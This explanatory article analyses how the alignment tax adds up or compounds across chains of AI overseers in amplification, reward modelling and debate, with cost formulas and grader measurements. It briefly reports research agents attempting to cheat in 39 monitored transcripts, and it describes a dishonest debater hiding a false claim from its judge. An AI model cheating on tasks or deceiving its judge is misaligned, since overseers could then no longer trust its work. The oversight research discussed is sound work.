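# How the alignment tax accumulates over the steps of recursive oversight schemes

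## Chains of AI overseers and the cost of aligning each one

Recursive oversight schemes are proposals for training a series of AI models in which each model helps supervise the training of the next, stronger one. Humans supervise the first model and, in most versions, keep some role in the later steps. The aim is alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, even in work that no human could check alone. This supervision takes computing power, human labor and time, and a developer who skips it may get a similar model sooner or for less money. AI researchers call the extra time and expense the alignment tax.

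A developer might start with a model, generation 0, whose work people can still check unaided. Generation 0 helps the developer's staff supervise the training of a somewhat stronger model, generation 1, which then helps with generation 2, and so on up to generation 6, the model the developer wants. An oversight step is all the work by which one generation, with or without humans, supervises the training of the next, so this chain has six steps. Each step has its own alignment tax, and the combined size of the six taxes is not obvious.

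### Why human judgement may not be enough

To train a model on a task, developers need a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the usual sources. A program can compute the signal for tasks such as sorting numbers or winning at Go. For most other tasks, people have to supply it by demonstrating the task or judging the model's attempts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for chatbots, uses human judgments. People compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to score well with the reward model.

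Both routes fail when people can neither perform the task nor judge it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, gives two examples. One is a move by the Go program AlphaGo, which a human overseer may have no means of assessing. The other is a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Lawyers could verify the contract if paid for enough hours, though the cost might be prohibitive, whereas more time might not make it possible to assess the Go move at all.

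In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought that developers had met only the first difficulty. Some records of models' work were long enough for reviewers to want another model's help, he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), but nothing in them was beyond human understanding. Once something is, reviewers lose the ground truth that lets them find a fault, fix it and check again. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in early 2026 that alignment was still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced. By that September, OpenAI's chief scientist sounded less comfortable, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that results become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable, and that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading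 its models' written reasoning to monitor them.

In nested scalable oversight, a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain is supposed to keep the gap between overseer and model small at every step. A person might be unable to oversee generation 6 alone but able to do so with generation 5 as an assistant. This approach assumes that capabilities rise in modest increments, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, and that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state the second assumption explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and concede that it has exceptions. Judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, though an accompanying explanation gives the judge something easier to check.

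### Three schemes, one contract

The best-known schemes all date from 2018. To compare them, suppose a company has asked a model to draft a long contract for a large purchase, and nobody on its staff can read the whole thing.

Iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot judge the whole contract can still divide up the job. A lawyer splits the question of whether the contract is sound into questions about price, liability and how the two interact, gives them to several copies of the current model, and assembles the answers. In this step, called amplification, an overseer uses several copies of a model, or more thinking time, to judge better than one copy could. The process is slow, so the developer then trains a new model to reproduce its results in a single call, a step called distillation. The new model can answer the sub-questions of a still larger job. OpenAI tried the method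 on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithm in the human's place. The models did about as well as models that had learned directly from correct answers. These results are encouraging about performance, but they don't show what resources the method would need with real people and large models.

In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, a person still rates the AI's work but has better assistants. The developer first trains an agent on narrow jobs that a person can grade, which for a contract might mean summarising each party's obligations or checking the cross-references. With that agent's help, the person can rate whole contracts. The developer uses these ratings to train a reward model, and uses that model to train the drafting agent. The assistant's job has to be simpler than the job it helps to judge, and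 the human's share of the evaluation shrinks with each round. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They also suggested that developers might in practice train all the agents together, perhaps as copies of one model. There would then be no separate alignment tax for each step.

In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge. One defends the contract, the other looks for a flaw and points to the few lines that contain it, and the judge reads only those. Shah and colleagues, who plan to concentrate on debate, say it depends on getting away with a lie being harder than refuting one. This may not hold, because a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts such that neither side can tell which part is false. Debate is also demanding to train, because each exchange takes several turns and the judge has to weigh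 opposing arguments, while an ordinary rater only compares answers. Debate alone doesn't form a chain of overseers, because the opponent is a copy of the model and not a predecessor. It becomes part of a chain when developers let models they have come to trust do some of the judging, which Shah and colleagues allow for.

### What the laboratories plan now

Current plans are looser than the schemes of 2018, but they still rely on one generation of AI to help align the next. OpenAI's former Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

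Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. That model would then work out the next steps. People can check the first such model because alignment research is their own field. Hubinger calls this a very good plan but doubts that it relieves humans of the hard problems, partly because the automated researcher may need more time than developers in a race have. Pachocki, at OpenAI, describes a similar plan to build an automated AI researcher, iterate with it on alignment, and build up safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for increasingly capable models.

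In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test of one link in such a chain. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic estimated that it was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the normal alignment procedure.

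If that figure carried over to a whole chain, the tax on each step might be very small. But the comparison appears to cover only the finished recipe, not the 60 hours spent searching for it. People already knew how to judge the result, because existing benchmarks measured success. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. The research agents needed monitoring too. In the wider study, a model read about 1,600 of their transcripts and found attempts at cheating in 39.

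### The alignment tax and its three kinds

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety discussion, defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This cost includes money, developers' time, computing power and lost performance. The tax can range from zero, which leaves nobody with a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to so high that alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. Paul Christiano, who co-invented iterated amplification, distinguishes two responses to a tax between these extremes. Developers and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it.

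Leike divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the launch of ChatGPT.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. The first version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of translation and question answering. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original training data back in. The tax can also be negative, as when people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

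A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, which covers researchers, raters, software and compute. Leike's rough guess was that the development tax for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this tax did not depend on the size of the model.

The time-to-deployment tax is the extra calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned well enough to use. OpenAI needed about nine months for GPT-3. Later, with code and data to reuse, three months were enough for a fairly good model. Leike warned against assuming that this trend will continue, because models whose work people struggle to evaluate will need new methods and infrastructure.

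Lost performance and spent money are hard to add together. Leike therefore measures lost performance by the extra inference compute needed to restore it, where inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses to produce its answers. Suppose an aligned model matches the unaligned one only if it writes two answers each time and the better one is kept, a procedure known as best-of-2. Every task then uses twice the compute, so the performance tax is 100%. This is an overhead factor of 2, meaning the compute used with oversight divided by the compute used without it.

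In Leike's other example, a model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and the post puts the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. By the logic of the first example it should be 30%, since the unaligned model would have generated one of the four answers anyway. The higher figure is right only if the four answers come on top of a failed first attempt. A more serious limit is that best-of-2 requires a person or program to recognise the better answer. On tasks beyond human judgement that ability is missing, so the extra compute may help less than the formula implies.

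How much tax is bearable depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a product in a competitive market, whereas a model that only does alignment research might bear a tenfold or even hundredfold tax. The middle generations of a chain could also bear a tax that large if the developer uses them as overseers and never sells them. In Leike's example, the automated alignment work for a new system would cost 1% of development before tax. A 1,000% tax on that work raises it to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. But Leike added that the next generation's performance tax must not be much higher than the current one's, or performance taxes will end up "compounding from generation to generation".

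### What the tax is measured against

The overhead factor for a chain of overseers is its cost divided by that of the unaligned baseline, the cheapest way to train a model of the same capability without the oversight scheme. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes Christiano's aim as an agent as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm, with a reasonable amount of training overhead. Leike and colleagues set a stricter goal, that training aligned agents should have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other approaches. An aligned system is competitive if its cost, performance and release date are close enough to the baseline's that developers could choose it.

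The baseline already includes some supervision, because a developer with no interest in recursive oversight still wants a model that follows instructions and pays to train it to do so. Shah and colleagues describe ordinary post-training as working within a fixed supervision budget, spent on human raters and compute for automated graders. Only spending beyond that budget counts toward the chain's alignment tax. Leike's 5–20% for InstructGPT is therefore too high an estimate of the extra cost of one oversight step, because Leike was comparing InstructGPT with a bare pretrained model, and much of the work that separates the two is now part of making any product.

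On the hardest tasks, it is uncertain what an equally capable unaligned model would cost. If ordinary raters cannot judge the work, ordinary training may not reach the same capability on any budget, and amplified oversight would make the model more capable as well as safer. OpenAI presented iterated amplification as useful for both purposes. The extra cost of alignment at such a step could be small or even negative. It is larger where tests or other automatic checks supply a good training signal, because a developer that ignores alignment then needs few raters.

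Suppose each of the six steps costs more than its unaligned equivalent. These extra costs might add, multiply, or do neither. If every step has an overhead factor of 2, costs that only add make the whole chain twice as expensive as its baseline, while costs that multiply could make the last step 2⁶ = 64 times as expensive. Costs multiply only if the overhead at one step raises the cost of the next, for example if a weakened generation makes its successor more expensive to train. They neither add nor multiply when developers pay for something once and use it in all six steps, as OpenAI did with the code and data that cut nine months to three.

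## When the costs of successive steps add and when they multiply

The costs of the six steps add if each step's extra cost stays within that step, and multiply if it carries over to the next generation. In a scheme that skips distillation, every answer the finished system gives incurs the extra cost. The developer also has to train generations 1 to 5, which a rival who only wants generation 6 does not need.

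We can compare these possibilities with a simple model derived from first principles, not from any published estimate. Its inputs are round numbers for illustration. It includes compute and paid labor but not delay, and we assume that every step works the first time.

Let n be the number of oversight steps, here 6, and let k be the overhead factor of a step. Let C₁ be the cost of training generation 1 without the oversight scheme, C₂ that of generation 2, and so on up to C₆. Assume that each generation costs three times as much to train as the one before. With C₁ as the unit, the six generations cost 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243, or 364 in total. Generation 0 adds nothing because the developer already has it.

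### Costs that stay within one step

In the simplest case, overseeing a generation raises the cost of that generation and has no effect on the others. The developer pays k × C₁ for the first, k × C₂ for the second, and altogether

k × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ).

With k = 2, the chain takes 728 units, twice the 364 that the same six models would take without oversight. The ratio would be the same with three steps or thirty, because each step adds twice as much to the total as to the baseline. A factor of 2 is reasonable to try, since *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports roughly twice the usual compute per question for OpenAI's toy tasks.

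Real overhead factors will probably differ from step to step. The factor for the whole chain is their average, weighted by training cost. Generation 6 alone accounts for 243 of the 364 units. Suppose oversight adds 100% to the cost of generation 1 and the percentage halves with each generation, down to about 3% for generation 6. The whole chain then costs less than 6% more than its baseline. If the percentages are reversed, it costs 80% more. A developer can therefore afford very expensive oversight of the small early models, but not an overhead that grows along with the models.

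Christiano, one of the inventors of iterated amplification, has aimed for overhead that shrinks in this way. *Prize for probable problems*, his 2018 forum post, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the scheme was doomed. When a commenter asked how much overhead would count, Christiano answered that the goal was a proportional overhead that falls to zero as the AI becomes more complex. A constant overhead of one or ten times the cost of the unaligned AI would be grounds for pessimism, and an overhead that grew faster than that cost would mean doom. An overhead of one times the unaligned cost is a factor of 2, so by this standard a chain with k = 2 at every step would be grounds for pessimism even if costs never multiply.

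Some costs are paid only once. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers whether a fixed amount of alignment work could produce a solution that works for every later generation. If finding it costs F, the chain costs F plus the ordinary cost of the models, and the overhead factor moves closer to 1 with every model the developer trains. Leike argues that the size of this tax then matters little, unless the total comes very close to what humanity could raise in time. Nobody has such a solution, but reusable code and data are also one-off costs.

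### Costs that the next generation inherits

Suppose again that k = 2, but that the whole overhead now carries over to the next generation. Generation 1 costs twice its baseline. The cost of generation 2 has already doubled before its own oversight begins, and that oversight doubles it again, so it costs four times its baseline. By generation 6 the cost is

kⁿ × Cₙ = 2⁶ × 243 = 64 × 243,

or 15,552 units. A 10% tax means k = 1.1, and 1.1⁶ = 1.77. A tax that looks harmless at any single step thus adds 77% to the cost of the last generation.

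Spending money on one generation does not normally have this effect. If the developer pays for twice as many hours of rating for generation 3, generation 4 is no more expensive to train. Lost performance, however, can affect later generations. If alignment training leaves generation 3 somewhat worse at finding mistakes in generation 4's work, the developer has two options. Having generation 3 check everything twice makes generation 4 more expensive. Accepting a poorer training signal makes generation 4 weaker, and so a worse overseer for generation 5. Only experiments can establish how large this inherited performance tax is in practice.

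Inheritance can also be partial. Let f be the share of a step's extra cost that carries over to all later generations. Each of the n − 1 earlier steps then multiplies the cost of the last generation by 1 + f × (k − 1), and the last generation's own oversight multiplies it by k:

k × (1 + f × (k − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.

With k = 2 and six steps, the last generation costs 2 times its baseline if nothing carries over, 3.2 times if a tenth does, 15 times if half does, and 64 times if everything does. The same carryover raises the cost more in a longer chain. With thirty steps, carrying over a tenth is enough to make the last generation cost about 32 times its baseline.

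All these figures hold only if the inherited overhead applies to the entire cost of training. A weak overseer mainly makes oversight more expensive, and oversight may be a small part of the total. In Leike's example, automated alignment work costs 1% of the development of a new system before any tax. If inheritance doubled the cost of that work at each of six steps, it would rise to 64% of the development cost, and the overhead factor would be about 1.6. Four more steps would bring it to more than ten times the development cost, so a small starting share only delays the growth of the overhead. The factor would reach 64 within six steps only if the weakness of each generation affected nearly everything that went into the next. That might happen if generation 5 wrote most of the training data and software for generation 6.

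### Recursion without distillation

Rohin Shah, first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, once explained amplification using a person who gets more and more time to think. The person starts with one day to answer a question, and each step doubles the time, so after six steps an answer takes 2⁶ = 64 days. Shah suggested 13 doublings as a hopeful upper limit on what the person would need to match someone else's one-day answers on every subject. That is 8,192 days, or about 22 years, roughly as long as the other person had been alive.

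Shah deliberately left distillation out, and the answers get slower at every step as a result. The same thing happens when the overseer uses copies of a model. Let b be the number of calls the overseer makes to answer a question, where a call means running a model once, and say b = 5. At the first step, the overseer makes five calls to generation 0. At the second step, each of the five calls goes to another team that makes five calls of its own, which makes 25. After six levels, one answer takes

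bⁿ = 5⁶ = 15,625 calls

at the bottom of the tree. The calls higher up, which divide the questions and assemble the answers, bring the total to 19,531.

Most of this cost arises when people use the system, so it depends on how many answers they want. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) roughly estimates that a GPT-4-level model trains on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces 1,000 tokens per answer, so running it costs more than pretraining it after about 10 billion answers. If every answer took 15,625 calls of the same length, running the model would cost more than pretraining it after about 640,000 answers.

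A developer with a few hundred very important questions could still afford the whole tree, since 500 answers would cost less than a thousandth as much as pretraining the model. But using the tree to produce a million examples for training a new generation would cost about one and a half times as much as pretraining.

Distillation stops the number of calls from multiplying. After the first step, the developer trains generation 1 on the team's answers until it can give them in a single call. The overseer at the second step then makes five calls to generation 1, which should produce a result about as good as 25 calls to generation 0. At the sixth step, the overseer still makes only five calls, now to generation 5.

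With a million training questions per step, the six steps take 30 million calls in total, and the developer makes them only once. An undistilled tree would use as many calls in 1,920 answers. The total excludes the compute for training on the examples, which in the toy experiments was about as much as for generating them. Each step now takes only some multiple of its own baseline, as in the simple case, so a factor of 2 at every step means a factor of 2 for the chain.

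For example, in one task that Christiano and colleagues used, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the shuffle. To answer for 64 shuffles, the overseer asks where the item is after 32, and then where an item in that position goes after another 32. Without distillation, each half splits again until the method takes 64 separate look-ups, as many as following the item one shuffle at a time. If the model has already learned to answer for 32 shuffles, the overseer needs only two calls to it to answer for 64.

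Christiano and colleagues note that running the decompositions directly would be inefficient for all five of their tasks. Their training procedure breaks each question down by only one level, and the developer can discard the tree of subquestions after training. The trained model may reach its answers by a completely different route, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Distillation can keep the compute per answer constant only where such shortcuts exist, and some tasks have none. For example, training a model on the results of trying every combination would not teach it to guess a random password in one call.

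### How well distillation works in practice

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which Christiano posted on LessWrong in 2019, the program picked each move with 1,600 steps of search guided by a neural network. DeepMind then trained the network to pick good moves without the search, a step called distillation, and used the improved network to guide the next round of search. Nesting six such searches without distillation would take 1,600⁶ steps per move, or about 17 billion billion.

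According to Forethought, after 40 days of training and 29 million games, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. A single call to the network could therefore do much of what earlier searches did, but it was still more than 2,000 points weaker than the network with search, and by then the network had stopped getting better at predicting the search's choices. Distillation made it practical to repeat the process, but some performance was lost at each step. Go is also an easy setting for oversight because the rules determine who has won.

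Forethought considers it unclear whether the same procedure would work for language models. It might stall early, need too many steps, or require rapidly growing numbers of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) to distil each new model. Growth alone would not add to the alignment tax, because the baseline models get bigger too. But if each distillation made the network a further 10% larger relative to the baseline model of the same capability, the final network would be 1.77 times the baseline's size after six steps, and every call to it would take that much more compute.

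The price of the overseers themselves is less of a worry. One commenter on the prize post pictured a chain in which each version hands the questions it is unsure about to the version before it, down to the human. Christiano replied that the AI one level down is generally no more expensive than the one above it, and that the procedure mainly relies on breaking problems into simpler pieces. Forethought's rules of thumb also imply that earlier generations are cheaper to call. Developers usually increase a model's parameters and its training data by the same factor, so tripling the training cost makes each call about 1.7 times as expensive. Five calls to generation 5 then cost about as much as three calls to generation 6.

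The commenter's picture does raise the possibility that distillation succeeds only in part. Let p be the share of questions that a generation cannot answer in one call and has to split into five for the generation below. Each question then leads on average to 5 × p further questions one level down, and across six levels the expected number of calls is

1 + 5p + (5p)² + … + (5p)⁶.

If a tenth of the questions at every level need splitting, an answer takes about two calls on average. If a fifth need splitting, it takes seven, and if half do, it takes about 400. Adding levels hardly changes the total when the fraction is below a fifth, but above that the total grows exponentially with the number of levels. A developer can therefore tolerate imperfect distillation, but only up to a limit that depends on how many pieces the overseer splits a question into.

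### The price of the intermediate generations

So far the baseline has been the same six models trained without oversight. But a rival who doesn't use the scheme may not need the first five, so the unaligned baseline for the whole chain is the cost of generation 6 alone, 243 units. Training all six generations costs 364 units even if oversight is free, which is 1.5 times the baseline. With an overhead factor of 2, the total is 728 units, or 3 times the baseline.

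In general, if each generation costs g times as much as the one before, the chain costs

k × g/(g − 1) × (1 − 1/gⁿ)

times its final training run. The last term is close to 1 for any chain that covers a lot of ground, so the number of steps matters much less than g. At g = 3, thirty steps would cost hardly more than six, relative to the much more expensive model they end with. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute for pretraining language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. With one generation a year at that pace, the intermediate models would add only a quarter to the final run.

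The result is different if the developer reaches the same final model in smaller steps. Generation 6 costs 3⁶ = 729 times as much to train as generation 0. A cautious developer might cover this distance in 12 or 24 steps instead of 6, so that no overseer has to judge a model much stronger than itself.

| Number of steps | Growth in training cost per step | Whole chain, relative to the final run, with free oversight | Same, with an overhead factor of 2 |
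|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

Taking smaller steps raises the total cost because the later intermediate models are nearly as large as the final one. The next-to-last generation costs a third as much as the last in the six-step chain and three quarters as much in the 24-step chain, where the generation before it still costs more than half as much as the last. Once the steps are small, doubling their number roughly doubles the total. The table uses a constant overhead factor of 2, but a smaller gap between overseer and model may make oversight cheaper.

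Weak amplification pushes developers towards small steps. Christiano and colleagues stress that amplification need not be efficient, as long as it helps at all. Ten copies of a model that together do 10% better than one copy still provide a useful training signal. Each step is then easier to achieve, but a developer who gains so little per step will need many steps.

However, the intermediate generations add their full extra cost only when they are separate models built only for oversight. AlphaGo Zero's successive models were one network at different points in its training, and in the toy experiments a single model learned from an amplified version of itself as both improved. When the generations are stages of one training run, the rival has to pay for most of that run as well, and the chain's factor falls back towards k. The same is true if the developer would have trained and sold the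 intermediate models anyway.

### Telling the cases apart

A chain can have more than one of these problems. If the intermediate generations are separate models and each inherits the full overhead of its predecessor, the six steps together cost about 77 times the final training run, compared with 64 times for generation 6 alone. An undistilled tree would also add the cost of its calls every time somebody asked a question.

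To work out the total overhead of a chain, a developer therefore needs a few measurements beyond the overhead factor of a single step. The developer can make most of these after two or three steps.

| Case | Cost over six steps | A real chain is in this case if | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | A fixed sum, whatever the number of steps | The developer can reuse the same methods, data and software for every generation | How much of the spending on one step recurs at the next |
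| Overhead stays within its step | 2 times the cost of the same six models, if k = 2 | Overseeing one generation leaves the cost of the next unchanged | The overhead factor of each step, and whether it rises along the chain |
| The next generation inherits the overhead | 64 times the baseline for generation 6 if k = 2, or 1.77 times if k = 1.1 | Alignment training weakens a generation, and its weakness makes the next one proportionally more expensive | The cost of training the same successor with an aligned overseer and with an otherwise equal one that has lost no performance |
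| Recursion without distillation | 15,625 calls per answer, with 5 calls per level | The finished system still works through the whole tree | Calls per answer as the number of levels grows, and the share of questions a new generation cannot answer in one call |
| Extra intermediate generations | 1.5 times the final training run, or 3 times if k = 2 | The intermediate generations are separate models that the developer would not otherwise train | The cost of those models, and the growth in training cost from one generation to the next |

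## Measuring the extra compute of one oversight step

Published measurements of an oversight step's overhead factor, k in the formulas above, come from toy experiments or cover only single components, such as graders. They are enough for rough estimates, but those estimates depend a lot on which compute the developer counts.

### What to count

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) uses the common rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generation takes about two. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much compute as generating one.

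Suppose generation 6 writes an answer, generation 5 judges it in five calls of the same length, and the developer trains generation 6 on the answer once. Writing takes 1 unit of compute, training takes 3, and the five calls to the smaller generation 5 take about 2.9. The overhead factor is (1 + 3 + 2.9)/(1 + 3), or about 1.7.

Arithmetic operations are a poor guide to running time, though. By the rule of thumb, writing answers should take a quarter of the compute in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts. But *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on two language models for Cantonese, shows that writing took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger in the longer of two reinforcement learning stages. For the larger model, a few very long answers accounted for most of the wait. If calls to the overseer are just as slow, the five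 calls in the example raise the factor to about 3.3.

A developer should therefore record GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) as well as tokens. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares reward schemes by giving each the same budget of generated tokens, counting samples that are later discarded, and listing the GPU-hours for each stage of training. A model can learn more from each update under one scheme than under another, yet learn less per token. The total should also include failed runs, which raised the compute for the longer stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours.

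The extra compute of an oversight step depends as much on the baseline as on the overseer. In the shorter stage of the same project, calculating the rewards took about 11 seconds in a run of nearly three hours. With a baseline like that, almost all the compute a model-based overseer uses is extra. If ordinary training would have used a model as grader anyway, the extra is only the difference in compute between the two graders.

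Oversight also applies to only part of a generation's training, since pretraining on ordinary text needs no judge. If the overseen stage uses a share s of the baseline compute and has an overhead factor of k, the factor for the whole generation is 1 + s × (k − 1). With k = 3.3, that is 1.2 if the stage uses a tenth of the compute and 2.2 if it uses half. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, so s may be large.

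One-time costs should be left out of k and added to the total as a fixed sum. Leike's estimate of 5–20% for InstructGPT, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, includes some one-time costs, such as software. If a developer spent 20% of the cost of generation 1 on such work and could reuse all of it, the sum would be less than 0.1% of the cost of generation 6. But Leike doesn't break down the estimate, so it is unclear how much of the money went on things that a later model could reuse. Leike also thought that the effort might grow with the model, because an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

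### The 2018 amplification experiment

The factor of 2 in the earlier examples comes from Christiano and colleagues, who measured a complete scheme, although on very simple problems. They trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on five kinds of puzzle:

- following an item through up to 64 repetitions of a shuffle
- working out the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another
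- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. For example, to find the value of a variable, the program looked up the variable's definition, asked the model for the values of the two variables in it, and looked up the result of combining them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to call even this program as rarely as possible, as if it were an expensive human expert, so they trained another network to imitate it. The imitator answered many questions, calling the current model several times for each, and the model trained on these answers. All these steps ran at the same time, so the answers improved as the model did. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew,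 up to 64, whenever the model reproduced at least 85% of the answers.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with a baseline trained directly on the true answers. Amplification needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much compute per question. The doubling came from producing the answers. Each answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model and as many to the imitator, and the model then trained on it about 10 times. The researchers estimated that producing an answer took about as long as all the training on it. A parallel worker produced the answers during training, so the experiment took no more wall-clock time.

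Without reuse, the overhead would have been much larger. If producing an answer costs as much as ten rounds of training on it, and the model trains on it r times, the factor is

1 + 10/r.

This gives a factor of 2 for ten uses, 3 for five uses and 11 for a single use. Counting operations gives somewhat lower figures. Ten rounds of training take as much compute as 30 calls, and producing the answer takes 6 to 20 calls, so the factor would be between 1.2 and 1.7 if a call to the imitator uses as much compute as a call to the model. The published figure of 2 is an estimate of running time, and it may be higher because generation is slow.

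The factor stays near 2 however many levels of splitting a question would need. Because of distillation, a question six levels deep takes the same 3 to 10 calls as a question one level deep, and the model trains on it the same number of times. Accuracy does change with depth, and this affects performance more than the compute per question.

The model also read each list of facts only once and reused the result for many questions and all their parts. This made training about ten times faster, because most of the compute in these puzzles goes into reading the list rather than answering any one question about it. Copies of a model checking different clauses of a long contract could similarly share one reading of it. Ordinary training can share the reading too, so this saving does not necessarily lower k.

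Even in these experiments, k was a little above 2, because the extra training steps multiply the extra compute per question. If amplification needed 20% more steps, for example, k would be 2.4.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to real tasks. The program that split the questions knew a correct method for every puzzle and required no paid labor. Christiano and colleagues point out that imitating a person on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model, and each call to such an imitator could take as much compute as a call to the model being trained. The training questions must also include every kind of sub-question that arises. In the experiment, a single set of puzzles covered both the main questions and their sub-questions. In a real system, the developer might have to train on many sub-questions that are of no interest in themselves, which would increase the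 number of training steps.

The assumption that a model can train on each answer ten times seems least likely to hold. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would use the amplified overseer to train a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning. In that case the overseer has to judge the model's own attempts, which go out of date as the model changes. Developers typically use such attempts only once or a few times, so the compute the judge uses at each training step matters more.

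### What graders cost in current training

Much of today's reinforcement learning uses one model to grade another, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. These graders are much simpler than an amplified overseer, but they show how much compute a single round of judging takes.

In the runs that *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes, each training step took 40 seconds for writing answers, 60 for grading and 15 for updating the model. Without the grading it would have taken 55 seconds, so the overhead factor was 2.1 in time. Another grader cut grading to 18 seconds, with only a slight loss of final performance on a test of medical advice. The developer can also grade each answer as soon as it is finished, while the model is writing others. A step then takes

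max(writing, grading) + updating.

| Grading time | Step with grading after writing | Step with grading during writing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 115 seconds (factor 2.1) | 75 seconds (factor 1.4) |
| 18 seconds | 73 seconds (factor 1.3) | 55 seconds (factor 1.0) |

In the last cell, overlapping the stages lowers the time-to-deployment tax because nobody has to wait for the grader. The grader still does as much work as before, so the total compute is unchanged.

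Stricter checking can take longer. *JURY-RL* (2026) compares two ways of verifying the answers to 128 mathematics questions per training step. Using a language model with 72 billion parameters as a judge added about 80 seconds to each step. Using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, added about 200 seconds but gave a formal guarantee. Checking only the model's most common answer to each question, rather than all its attempts, kept both times down.

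Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how good a grader needs to be. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using rewards from a dozen graders. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, took about half a second on one H100 chip to grade a medical answer, or 14 GPU-hours for a run with 96,000 answers. On average, training with this grader produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each comparison.

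The same measurements show why prices are a bad unit for k. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Opus cost 296 times as much but used only 3.9 times as many tokens. Part of the difference in tokens arose because Opus had instructions to think longer and to grade one criterion at a time, whereas Gemma graded up to three. With the same instructions, Opus used 1.4 times as many tokens as Gemma. A laboratory that runs its own models pays for chips and electricity, so list prices would give it a misleading overhead factor.

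These results are less encouraging for a chain of overseers, where the overseer is weaker than the model it grades, because nearly every grader in the study was larger than the model it graded. The nearest equivalent to a chain was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the verdicts of another copy of itself. It ended up worse than before training, although those verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of much stronger models. This was only one run, but it suggests that weak overseers may need amplification, which raises k with every additional call.

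Long pieces of work are also more expensive to judge than short answers. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied graders for investment banking tasks that take a human banker five hours on average. An AI agent produces spreadsheets and presentations, and the grader checks them against a rubric of about 100 criteria. Grading the work once cost 0.7 to 5.6 times as much as producing it.

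If training on the work takes three times as much compute as writing it, this range corresponds to an overhead factor of 1.2 to 2.4. If writing takes 81% of the time, as it did for the smaller Cantonese model, the factor is 1.6 to 5.5. Both ranges are rough, because Dücker and colleagues measured the price of access to the models, and the graders were different models from the agents. The ranges still make it doubtful that k = 2 is a safe upper limit for long tasks.

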